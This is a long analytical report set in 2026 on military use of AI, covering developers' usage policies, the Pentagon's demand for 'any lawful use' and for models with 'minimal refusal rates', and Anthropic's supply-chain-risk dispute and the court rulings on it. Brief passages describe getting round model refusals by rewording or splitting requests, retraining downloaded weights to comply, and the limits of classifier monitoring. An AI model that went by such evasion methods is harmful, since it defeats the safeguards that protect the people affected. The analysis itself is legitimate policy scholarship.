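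Legal risk may also have mattered. IHRB says Microsoft was alarmed that the servers were in Europe, where it might have been held responsible for the recordings under EU law. Israel's justice ministry had warned of a similar risk in 2022, saying that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Microsoft has not given legal risk as a reason, but a company facing possible prosecution would be unlikely to do so.

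The evidence suggests that Microsoft would probably not have cut the services off without the August investigation, whatever its employees did. It might well have cut them off without the encampment and the sit-in, though perhaps more slowly. Staff pressure was one of several causes, and unlike in the Maven case, no executive has called it the decisive one.

### What continued after September 2025

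The decision did little immediate harm to Unit 8200. Israeli military officials told local news outlets that the unit had expected it and had backed up its data, according to Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*. The officials had good reason to play down the damage, but the reported plan to move the recordings to Amazon makes their account plausible. Berger, a legal scholar, thinks the longer-term effect could be larger, because intelligence agencies that saw a supplier cut off Unit 8200 may stop relying on private companies, especially foreign ones. They might also demand contracts like the one reported for Nimbus.

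Most of Microsoft's business with the Israeli military was unaffected. The company confirmed in June 2026 that it still supplies the defence ministry with software, consulting, Azure and AI services, including translation. In late 2025, No Azure for Apartheid said more than 600 subscriptions remained. The campaign has won very little of what it first demanded. Hattle still thinks the cut-off was significant, because no American technology company had previously suspended any service to the Israeli military during the war.

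Microsoft closed its inquiry on 4 June 2026 with a five-page summary. Besides the stricter contract reviews and the reporting channel that Smith had already announced, the company promised to check periodically that sensitive projects still complied with its policies. It also said it would review how it manages employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments, presumably because a clearance can prevent them from telling headquarters what a customer is doing. By then, the head of Microsoft's Israeli business and several other managers had left, and IHRB reports that the subsidiary now answers to Microsoft France. These changes could make future misuse easier to detect, which the 2025 cut-off alone did not do.

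The protests have also continued, with members of No Azure for Apartheid demonstrating outside a Microsoft conference in San Francisco that same week. In August, a year after the encampment, Nasr told the Seattle television station KIRO 7 that the cut-off was "validation that direct action works" but that Microsoft should sever all ties with the Israeli military (*One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026).

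Investors have become a larger part of the campaign. Shareholders with more than $300 million in Microsoft stock, almost four times the 2025 total, have filed another proposal for a public report on whether the company's human rights checks work, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). Shareholders are due to vote on it on 8 December 2026.

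## What do frontier AI developers' usage policies forbid, and who can change them?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies now forbid customers from using their models to develop weapons or help operate them, which is roughly the rule Microsoft's employees asked for in 2019. Both companies can exempt governments from the rule, and either can rewrite it without anyone else's consent. Google and Microsoft publish no rule for AI customers that mentions weapons. Meta's wording is the strictest, but it covers models that people can download and run on their own computers, where Meta cannot see how they use them.

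### The policies in force in late 2026

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the most detailed on weapons. It bars customers from using Claude, Anthropic's model, to design, modify or test weapons, to mount them on drones, or to write or run software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". A contractor who used Claude to write software linking the IVAS display to a rifle sight would break this rule. The policy restricts uses rather than industries, so a missile manufacturer may use Claude for its payroll.

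A separate rule on surveillance forbids tracking people without their consent through their location, movements, biometrics or communications. Anthropic's examples include "battlefield management", facial recognition and predictive policing. The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), it mostly clarifies older rules and draws on misuse the company saw over the past year, including in weapons development and surveillance. It also adds controls on physical equipment. For instance, if Claude steers an unarmed drone near people without a human approving its commands, a qualified person must be able to watch the drone and stop it.

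OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, have one line on weapons, forbidding their "development, procurement, or use". They also forbid any use for national security, policing or intelligence that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved. For customers with that approval, the principles for national security partnerships that OpenAI published in July 2026 matter more. These rule out mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or official oversight, but not intelligence work or offensive military operations.

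The word "domestic" narrows the first of those limits. OpenAI defines domestic surveillance as a government monitoring its own population or other people within its jurisdiction. Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance of civilians, under which it cut off services to the Israeli unit in 2025, had no such restriction. Under OpenAI's principles, the same case might depend on whether the Palestinians whose calls the unit recorded were within Israel's jurisdiction, which lawyers could dispute.

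Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no clause on weapons, and Google dropped its separate pledge not to build them in 2025. The policy forbids tracking people without their consent and generating content that facilitates violence. Read literally, these clauses would exclude much military work, but the policy allows Google to make exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm.

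Microsoft's code of conduct relies on a similarly broad ban on harm. Since June 2026 the code has applied to every model that customers run through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, according to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert. Anthropic's policy also applies to customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider, so a customer may have to follow two companies' rules.

Meta releases its Llama models for others to download. The Llama terms that Microsoft reproduces for its customers forbid uses that risk death or injury, including those related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On a strict reading, this bars armed forces from using Llama at all. But Meta announced in November 2024 that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

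| Developer | Weapons | Surveillance | Exceptions for governments | Who may amend | How the developer finds and punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No development, testing, targeting or fire control | No tracking of people without consent | Contracts may tailor the limits if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate | Anthropic, about once a year | Monitoring by its own team; warnings, limits, suspension or termination |
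| OpenAI | No development, procurement or use | No unauthorised monitoring or profiling of individuals; no live biometric identification in public | Case by case, for approved partners and uses | OpenAI | Monitoring; loss of access or other penalties, with an appeal |
| Google | No clause naming weapons | No tracking or monitoring without consent | A general exception for public benefit | Google | Automated systems and human review; notices, then restrictions for repeated breaches, with an appeal |
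| Meta (Llama) | No military or warfare use | No espionage | Announced separately in 2024 for US defence agencies and contractors | Meta | No view of downloaded copies; can take legal action if it learns of a breach |
| Microsoft | No clause naming weapons | No persistent tracking without consent; no facial recognition for US state or local police | State bodies may infer sensitive information about people if independent courts oversee them | Microsoft; customers must follow the latest version | Abuse monitoring and reports; loss of access at Microsoft's sole discretion |

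Each company writes the rules, decides whether a customer has broken them and chooses the penalty. The penalties suit ordinary users better than governments. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, describes email notices and possible restrictions on a person's Google account. These would have little effect on a defence ministry with its own contract.

Microsoft's exception for state bodies is also in some tension with Nadella's 2019 position. It applies only in countries with "a fair and independent judiciary", so the company must assess a country's courts before it can tell what that country's government is allowed to do.

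### How the text changes

OpenAI's terms explicitly forbade use for "military and warfare" until January 2024, as The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) recounts. The company removed those words in a revision dated 10 January. Its changelog describes the revision as making the policies clearer and giving more guidance on particular services. The changelog does not mention the military, so an employee who relied on it would not have learned of the ban's removal.

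OpenAI still bans weapons work by ordinary customers, so the deletion mainly affected the many military activities that involve no weapon directly, such as logistics, cybersecurity and much of intelligence analysis. Eighteen months later OpenAI signed a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, as did Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. All four were to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

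The companies have since become somewhat more open about revisions. Anthropic announced its latest policy 35 days before it took effect. OpenAI gave 30 days' notice and this time mentioned national security in the changelog. But notice doesn't give customers or staff the power to stop a change, and some changelog entries remain vague. Microsoft's entry for 15 June 2026 records only that the company updated its acceptable use policy "for clarity", so readers would have to compare the two versions to check whether that was all it did.

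A rule's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. OpenAI intends to build up "case law" on its national security principles as it considers each proposed use. It will share within the company what it learns, as far as legal and security obligations allow, but has not promised to publish the decisions. Outsiders could therefore read the principles without knowing how OpenAI interprets "appropriate human judgment".

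Employees had some part in writing these policies. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes listening sessions across the company and help from David Kris, an outside expert on national security. Microsoft is not known to have consulted its engineers as much before it signed the IVAS agreement, although OpenAI's management still made the decision. OpenAI also supports legislation on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A law would bind more firmly than any company policy, because a developer and the Pentagon could not change it between themselves.

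### The layers of restriction

Besides publishing a usage policy, a developer can negotiate limits into a contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor what customers do, and cut off those who break the rules. These measures can fail in different ways, so it matters which ones a company relies on.

The contract usually overrides the published usage policy, and a customer with enough bargaining power can ask for terms that remove most of the policy's restrictions. When OpenAI put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, in February 2026, the Pentagon wanted it for "all lawful uses". Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that this meant the company could impose no restrictions of its own.

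Outsiders also seldom see a negotiated contract in full. OpenAI published extracts from the agreement it made later that month for classified networks, but The Intercept (2026) pointed out that neither the company nor the government released the whole text. A limit in one clause may depend on a definition or an exception in another.

Trained refusals, by contrast, are part of the model, so they operate even where the developer cannot monitor the customer. In a reply that Amnesty International (2026) published, OpenAI said its "commercial" standards for model behaviour aim to prevent its models from facilitating violence, persecution or mass domestic surveillance. A user may get round a refusal by rewording the request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. The developer can also supply a different version of the model to a favoured customer. Anthropic already adjusts some of its automatic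 safeguards for approved customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences, whose legitimate work would otherwise repeatedly trigger them.

Developers monitor use with classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers for signs of misuse, and with people who review what the classifiers flag. This works only if the developer can see the traffic, but Microsoft approves some customers for modified abuse monitoring, and a classified network can keep out nearly all of a supplier's staff.

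OpenAI believes it has solved much of this problem. It explains in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it runs the models in the cloud, operates its own classifiers, and involves engineers and safety researchers with security clearances. The company says this lets it check independently that the Pentagon respects its limits. It is more cautious in the principles it published in July, where it accepts that in highly sensitive environments "our visibility may appropriately be limited".

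If the developer sees little, government inspectors have to do more of the checking, and they may not manage it either. OpenAI has written that traditional oversight becomes "nearly impossible" when small teams have to review systems working at machine speed.

The contract papers that The Intercept obtained reveal little about how much developers can see of the military's use of their tools. OpenAI's agreement of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section. This is weak evidence of a difference, since the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a clearer indication when he told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in an American airstrike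 that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war.

Cutting off access is the most forceful step a developer can take, but someone must first discover the breach, and the developer must have the right to act. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms. A supplier generally cannot quit an ordinary federal procurement contract even if the government breaches it. An other transaction agreement, the type the Army used for IVAS, can give the supplier wider rights if it negotiates them. A contract can also forbid the supplier to cut off access, as the Nimbus contract with Israel reportedly does. A customer that expects to be cut off can arrange for another supplier.

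### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon has tried to loosen the limits built into a model as well as those in the contract. The Intercept obtained a revised version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement through a freedom of information lawsuit and described it in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (September 2026). Under the revised agreement, OpenAI was to test and refine, among other things, "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates".

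Accounts differ on whether OpenAI ever agreed to this. A separate paper both sides signed on 6 February indicates that the company accepted the revised version. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase in an early draft, but that the company rejected it and the final contract omits it.

A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation, and days later said the document was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesperson added that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. The lawsuit had sought only final documents, and none of those released was labeled a draft. The Intercept is not a disinterested party, since it is also suing OpenAI over copyright, but its opinion of the company does not affect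 what the papers contain or the fact that the lawyer reversed the confirmation.

There is good evidence that the Pentagon asked for such models, but the evidence on whether OpenAI promised them is inconclusive. The agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all of its text. Publishing that paragraph would probably settle whether OpenAI made the promise.

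It is also unclear how much the phrase would have changed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks it probably meant few or no safeguards. It could also have meant only that the model should answer questions a consumer chatbot may refuse, such as a bomb-disposal team's questions about explosives. A model that refused such questions would be nearly useless to any army. The document does not list the requests that the Pentagon wanted the model to accept, so it fits both readings.

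OpenAI wrote in February that it was not giving the Pentagon models with the "guardrails off". That could be true even if the Pentagon's version refuses requests far less often than the public one. A list of what the military's version will and will not do would be more informative than a general assurance about safeguards, but OpenAI has not published one.

### From a headset to a hosted model

In 2019 Microsoft had no public rule against weapons work that employees could accuse it of breaking, so they had to ask for one. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI can now cite published usage policies, but their company may have lawfully exempted the customer they object to.

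The engineering work has also changed. Microsoft was building a device for one customer, and its engineers had to create each military function, such as the link to the rifle sight. A general-purpose model can already describe an image when a soldier asks it to. Often nobody at the developer builds the military function, so engineers have no specific task to refuse.

That contrast has limits, because developers also do some tailored work. Under its 2025 agreements, the Pentagon pays for prototypes. OpenAI's February agreement provides for company engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in the field.

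The layers differ between the two kinds of product, for example when soldiers ask for help picking out the people in a drone's video in order to attack them.

In 2019 Microsoft would have received this request as a specification for a headset that displays the drone's picture and outlines anyone in it. No public policy forbade this, and the function suited the contract because the Army's stated aim was to increase lethality. A recognition program of that kind outlines whatever its makers trained it to find, so the software could not have refused. Microsoft could have left the function out, which would have been the nearest equivalent to a refusal. Once soldiers had the headset, Microsoft would probably never have seen the video. It could have stopped updates or withdrawn the Azure services that IVAS needed, but software stored on the headset might have kept working for some time.

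If an analyst uploaded the video to a hosted model through an ordinary commercial account in late 2026, the request would break Anthropic's rules on targeting and tracking, and OpenAI's rules on weapons and unapproved national security work. Google's clauses on violence and tracking would probably cover it too. The contract would not change these rules, because an ordinary customer accepts the published terms.

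The model may well refuse if the analyst is frank about the purpose. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help prioritise drone strikes against particular fighters, according to The Intercept. But if the analyst asks only for a box around each person in the picture, the model cannot easily tell whether the request is for an attack or a mountain rescue. The developer's classifiers might still detect a pattern across many requests from the same account. The company could then suspend the account quickly, though the analyst would keep the answers already received.

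If the analyst works for the Pentagon under a negotiated agreement, the public ban may not apply, because Anthropic could tailor its restrictions and OpenAI could grant an exception. OpenAI states in its principles that targeting uses are "not categorically disallowed", although systems that automate much of the process need heightened scrutiny. A use probably qualifies for approval if the model marks people, an analyst checks the marks and a commander decides whether to attack, but a system that finds and attacks people without human authorisation or human-set limits does not.

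Cases between those two are harder. OpenAI does not ask for a human decision on every action if people have made informed choices about the type of target, area, duration and other constraints. A commander could therefore satisfy the principles as written by approving a category of target in one valley for six hours and letting the system select individual targets. OpenAI's February agreement is stricter in one practical respect, because it allows the models to run only in the cloud and not on the drone itself.

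The later layers are also weaker for this customer. The military's version of the model may refuse fewer requests than the public one. Classifiers and cleared staff may be able to check the request on a classified network, but a request to mark people in a video looks routine there, and the developer may never learn what the soldiers did with the answer. The developer could still suspend the service but might have no reason to.

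The soldiers could download a model such as Llama and run the request on their own computers. The model might refuse at first, but anyone with its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can retrain it to comply. Meta would not see the request and would have no account to suspend, so it would have less control than Microsoft had over a headset that still needed Azure.

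## What happened when the Pentagon demanded that AI developers drop their limits?

Anthropic kept two limits on how the military could use its model. The Pentagon responded by cutting the company off and designating it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security. Two federal courts have since disagreed over whether the government acted lawfully. OpenAI and Google agreed to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose and accepted weaker limits on the same two uses.

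### Anthropic's contract and its two red lines

Anthropic was already a military supplier. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a separate version, Claude Gov, which it accessed through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin based the order largely on undisputed facts.

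Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public usage policy. By January 2026 they permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But they had always excluded the company's two red lines: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. If the military had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak or a contractor.

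In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its two red lines.

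Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research and engineering. He objected to the use in weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task where a mistake could be so grave, an objection that could stop applying as models improve. His main objection to surveillance was that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, a problem that more capable models would make worse. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

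### The deadline of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

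Lin later pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that the company is a danger to national security and the other implies that it is essential. A government can need a product from a company it distrusts, but it would be unlikely to force a company it suspected of sabotage to keep supplying its troops.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth then announced the designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. In its *Statement on the comments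 from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic wrote that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had yet contacted it directly about the state of the negotiations.

Read literally, Hegseth's post would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounts. The formal letter that reached Anthropic on 4 March was much narrower. Amodei told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the letter applied only to their use of Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post in which he had attacked the Pentagon and OpenAI.

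Michael was still negotiating that morning. He emailed Amodei about the latest draft, saying "I think we are very close here," but no agreement followed. Two days earlier, he had described Anthropic in a memo as a hostile party that posed an unacceptable threat.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

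### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
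| Early order | 26 March: suspended the government's measures | 8 April: left the exclusion in force |
| Ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two judges to one |

In San Francisco, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Her strongest evidence came from the government's own documents. In a four-page memo, the only rationale on file, Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern before the dispute became public. The government also kept working with Anthropic afterwards on Mythos, the company's new model for defensive cybersecurity. But Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude,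 and MeriTalk noted that it could still lawfully choose another vendor.

The D.C. Circuit saw the same events differently in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the company's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The Pentagon had also become unsure that the model would work when needed, after a disagreement over whether the contract barred its use in a military operation then under way abroad. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

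The judges disagreed partly because the two laws differ, since a supplier can be "any person" without being an adversary. They also disagreed about motive and about how much the incidents mattered. In the best-documented refusal, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Lin found that Anthropic promptly helped fix the problem. The dispute over the operation seems to have begun with an Anthropic executive's remark to a contractor. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

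Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block work the contract allowed, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. An installed model does not change and Anthropic has no access to it, so the company could make such a change only in the next version. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it, but tests may miss a refusal that only an unusual request would trigger. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

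That worry applies to every frontier model, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. The government's case against Anthropic in particular therefore depends on distrust of the company. The Pentagon had some basis for this, since Anthropic had openly named lawful tasks that it did not want Claude to do. But a supplier that declares its limits in advance and offers to help with its own replacement is unlikely to commit sabotage. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

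The appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's ruling protects most of Anthropic's other business, including its work for civilian agencies. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

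By late November the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to do so, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins. Congress could also settle the matter for future disputes. In July a defence bill included language that would stop the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

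### The government's case against supplier limits

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Nadella made a similar argument for deferring to elected institutions in 2019, when he defended Microsoft's decision to sell to the military. In 2026 the Pentagon asserted this principle against a supplier and threatened penalties if the company disagreed. After the April order, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

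The government also had practical reasons for its demand, which Nadella had not needed when he defended the HoloLens contract. Commanders have to know before an operation what their equipment will do. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, officers with minutes to respond to an attack might have had to wait for approval from an executive who probably would not have known the classified facts needed to judge the request.

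The problem grows with the number of suppliers, because each company could define "mass surveillance" and "autonomous" differently. A military system that combined several companies' models would have to follow the strictest definition, or its operators would need to remember which rule applied to which component. A single set of laws, which Congress can change and courts can interpret, is much easier to work with. On this view, a supplier that wants tighter rules should ask Congress for them like anyone else.

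Amodei had already accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. In March he added that his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use rather than particular operations, and that the Pentagon could plan around them as it does around a missile's range. Anthropic's record partly supports him, because the limits had always been in the military's terms and the government's feedback on Claude's performance had been positive.

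The telephone call is the best objection to Anthropic's position, but it arose from an offer to be flexible. If a supplier can waive a limit, the military has a reason to call during an operation, which gives the supplier a part in it. A fixed limit avoids this. So a company that wants to stay out of military decisions should probably set few limits, define them tightly and grant no exceptions during a mission. A government that might need an exception in an emergency would find those terms unattractive.

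Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. A model's developer knows its failures better than most customers do, and can say it is unsafe for some purpose without claiming authority over the military. That reasoning is weaker for surveillance, since Claude might be very good at it. Anthropic's objection to surveillance relied on its view that the law had fallen behind, and Congress has a much better claim than a company to decide what the law should permit.

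All of this gives the government good reason to refuse a contract with limits it dislikes, but it does not explain why the Pentagon needed to do more than switch vendors. Hegseth had said he had many others to choose from, and Amodei had offered to make the switch easier.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on the day of the deadline. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation. OpenAI published the main clauses the next day and added new ones on 2 March, after critics argued that the first version still allowed domestic surveillance.

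| | General permission | Surveillance | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's military terms | Most national security work, with restrictions | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI, 27 February | "All lawful purposes" | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities | Model may not independently direct weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
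| OpenAI, added 2 March | Unchanged | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Unchanged |
| Google, as reported | "Any lawful government purpose" | Model should not serve domestic mass surveillance | Model should not serve autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |

Anthropic's limits would have applied even to uses the law allowed, while OpenAI's original limits mostly repeat the law. Including them in the contract has some value, because OpenAI could end the contract over a breach without waiting for a court to rule on the underlying law. But the Pentagon still decides most of what the limits mean. For example, it writes its own policy on when a weapon needs human control, so it can largely decide how much the weapons clause restricts.

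OpenAI says the contract protects it against later changes in law or policy by tying its limits to the versions in force when it signed. The published text supports that claim only in part. It gives a date for one document, the Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites for testing requirements. The clause on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, the two sides could reasonably disagree about which version applied.

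OpenAI relies more on its rule that its models run only in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. The rule is an obstacle for a drone that may lose its connection, but a weapon with a reliable data link could in principle take instructions from a cloud model.

The March amendment is stronger than OpenAI's February text. Suppose an agency buys phone-location data from a broker and asks a model to identify everyone who attended a protest and follow their movements. A bare "any lawful use" clause would allow this if the purchase and the analysis were legal, and the February text probably would not have stopped it. The amendment expressly forbids deliberately tracking Americans with commercially acquired data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

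Two phrases weaken the amendment. It prohibits only "intentional" surveillance, so an analyst who collected information on Americans while pursuing a foreign target might not break it. It also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which government lawyers could read as limiting the ban to what the law already prohibits. That reading is harder to defend because the amendment's next sentence records the Pentagon's understanding that the ban covers purchased data. It is less clear whether the parties signed this exact wording. On 3 March, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that they had agreed on the language but had not formally signed it. According to The Intercept, OpenAI's shifting public explanations that week raised more doubts than they settled.

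The amendment also weakens the Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic. Three days after Hegseth announced the designation, the Pentagon accepted a written limit on domestic surveillance from OpenAI, a competitor. It had told OpenAI that it considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. It could therefore hardly have found the limit itself intolerable. OpenAI presented its limits as a reading of the law, so the Pentagon did not have to concede that a supplier could forbid something lawful. Anthropic, by contrast, had asked for exceptions to lawful use and argued for them in public.

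OpenAI also kept more technical control than Anthropic ever had. It has "full discretion" over its safety systems, including its classifiers, and can update them while the military is using the service. If the Pentagon feared that a supplier might block a lawful task during an operation, it has at least as much reason to worry about OpenAI. The Pentagon accepted that risk from OpenAI, which had agreed to its central clause.

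On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies. Hegseth's January order applied to all AI contracts, so these agreements presumably include an "any lawful use" clause. They made any single supplier easier to replace, so a company that wants limits now has less bargaining power than Anthropic had in February.

Google's reported terms are looser than OpenAI's amended ones. In a contract, "should not" usually expresses an expectation, while "shall not" imposes a duty. If the wording is as reported, Google might struggle to prove a breach even if it learned of a use it disliked. Unless another clause gives Google a say, the military will in practice decide what counts as "appropriate human oversight". The reported phrase also leaves unclear whether approving a category of target in advance, as OpenAI's principles seem to allow, would be enough. The wording may still help a cautious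 Pentagon official argue against a use, but it gives Google little power to stop it.

### Microsoft's side in court

On 10 March, the day after Anthropic sued, Microsoft filed a supporting brief in San Francisco that asked the judge to suspend the designation temporarily. Its lawyers argued that the Pentagon was using a power designed for foreign adversaries against an American company over a contract dispute, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft takes Anthropic's side in DOD fight* (2026). They also warned of "severe economic effects that are not in the public interest", as quoted in The Indiana Lawyer's *Microsoft backs Anthropic, urging a judge to halt Pentagon’s actions*.

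Microsoft had a direct commercial interest because it builds Anthropic's models into products that it sells to the military. It told the judge that the designation imposed "substantial and wide-ranging costs and risks" on such suppliers. GeekWire saw the brief as a sign of the two companies' deepening ties. Microsoft is not on the D.C. Circuit's list of those who filed briefs, although former military leaders, former judges and several technology trade associations supported Anthropic in that case.

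Microsoft's brief is hard to reconcile with the broadest reading of Nadella's 2019 answer. An elected administration said it needed a technology without the supplier's restrictions, and Microsoft supported the supplier in court. Its lawyers endorsed limits close to Anthropic's, but they did not argue that a supplier may overrule the Pentagon on military policy. Microsoft can consistently hold that companies should sell to elected governments and that those governments should not punish a company for declining their terms. Nadella did not have to consider the second point in 2019, because Microsoft wanted the Army's contract and the Army had not threatened anyone to get the headset.

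## Did staff objection change the AI deals of 2026?

Staff objection probably helped strengthen one clause, the limit on domestic surveillance that OpenAI and the Pentagon added to their contract on 2 March. It won no binding limit in the contract Google signed about eight weeks later, although Google's employees had more warning, gathered more signatures and had partial support from one of the company's most senior engineers.

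### Letters across company lines

By 26 February, the day before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, employees of Google and OpenAI were signing an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They wanted both companies to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. These were Anthropic's two red lines, so the signers were asking their employers to side with a competitor.

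Google and OpenAI staff had a practical reason to organise together. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, they wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". They thought this would work only if nobody knew where the others stood. The Army could have replaced Microsoft on IVAS, which weakened the case for refusing. If every leading AI developer had kept the same limits, the Pentagon would have had no comparable supplier. But the letter covered only two companies, and xAI also accepted the Pentagon's terms.

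| Date (2026) | Appeal | Signers | Rough share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | "We Will Not Be Divided" | More than 160 at Google, more than 40 at OpenAI | 0.1% and at least 0.4% |
| 28 February | The same letter | 573 at Google, 93 at OpenAI | 0.3% and at least 0.9% |
| 10 March | The same letter | Nearly 900 in total | Split unknown |
| Late February | Letter to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist | About 250 | Unknown |
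| 9 March | Court brief supporting Anthropic | More than 30 | Very small |
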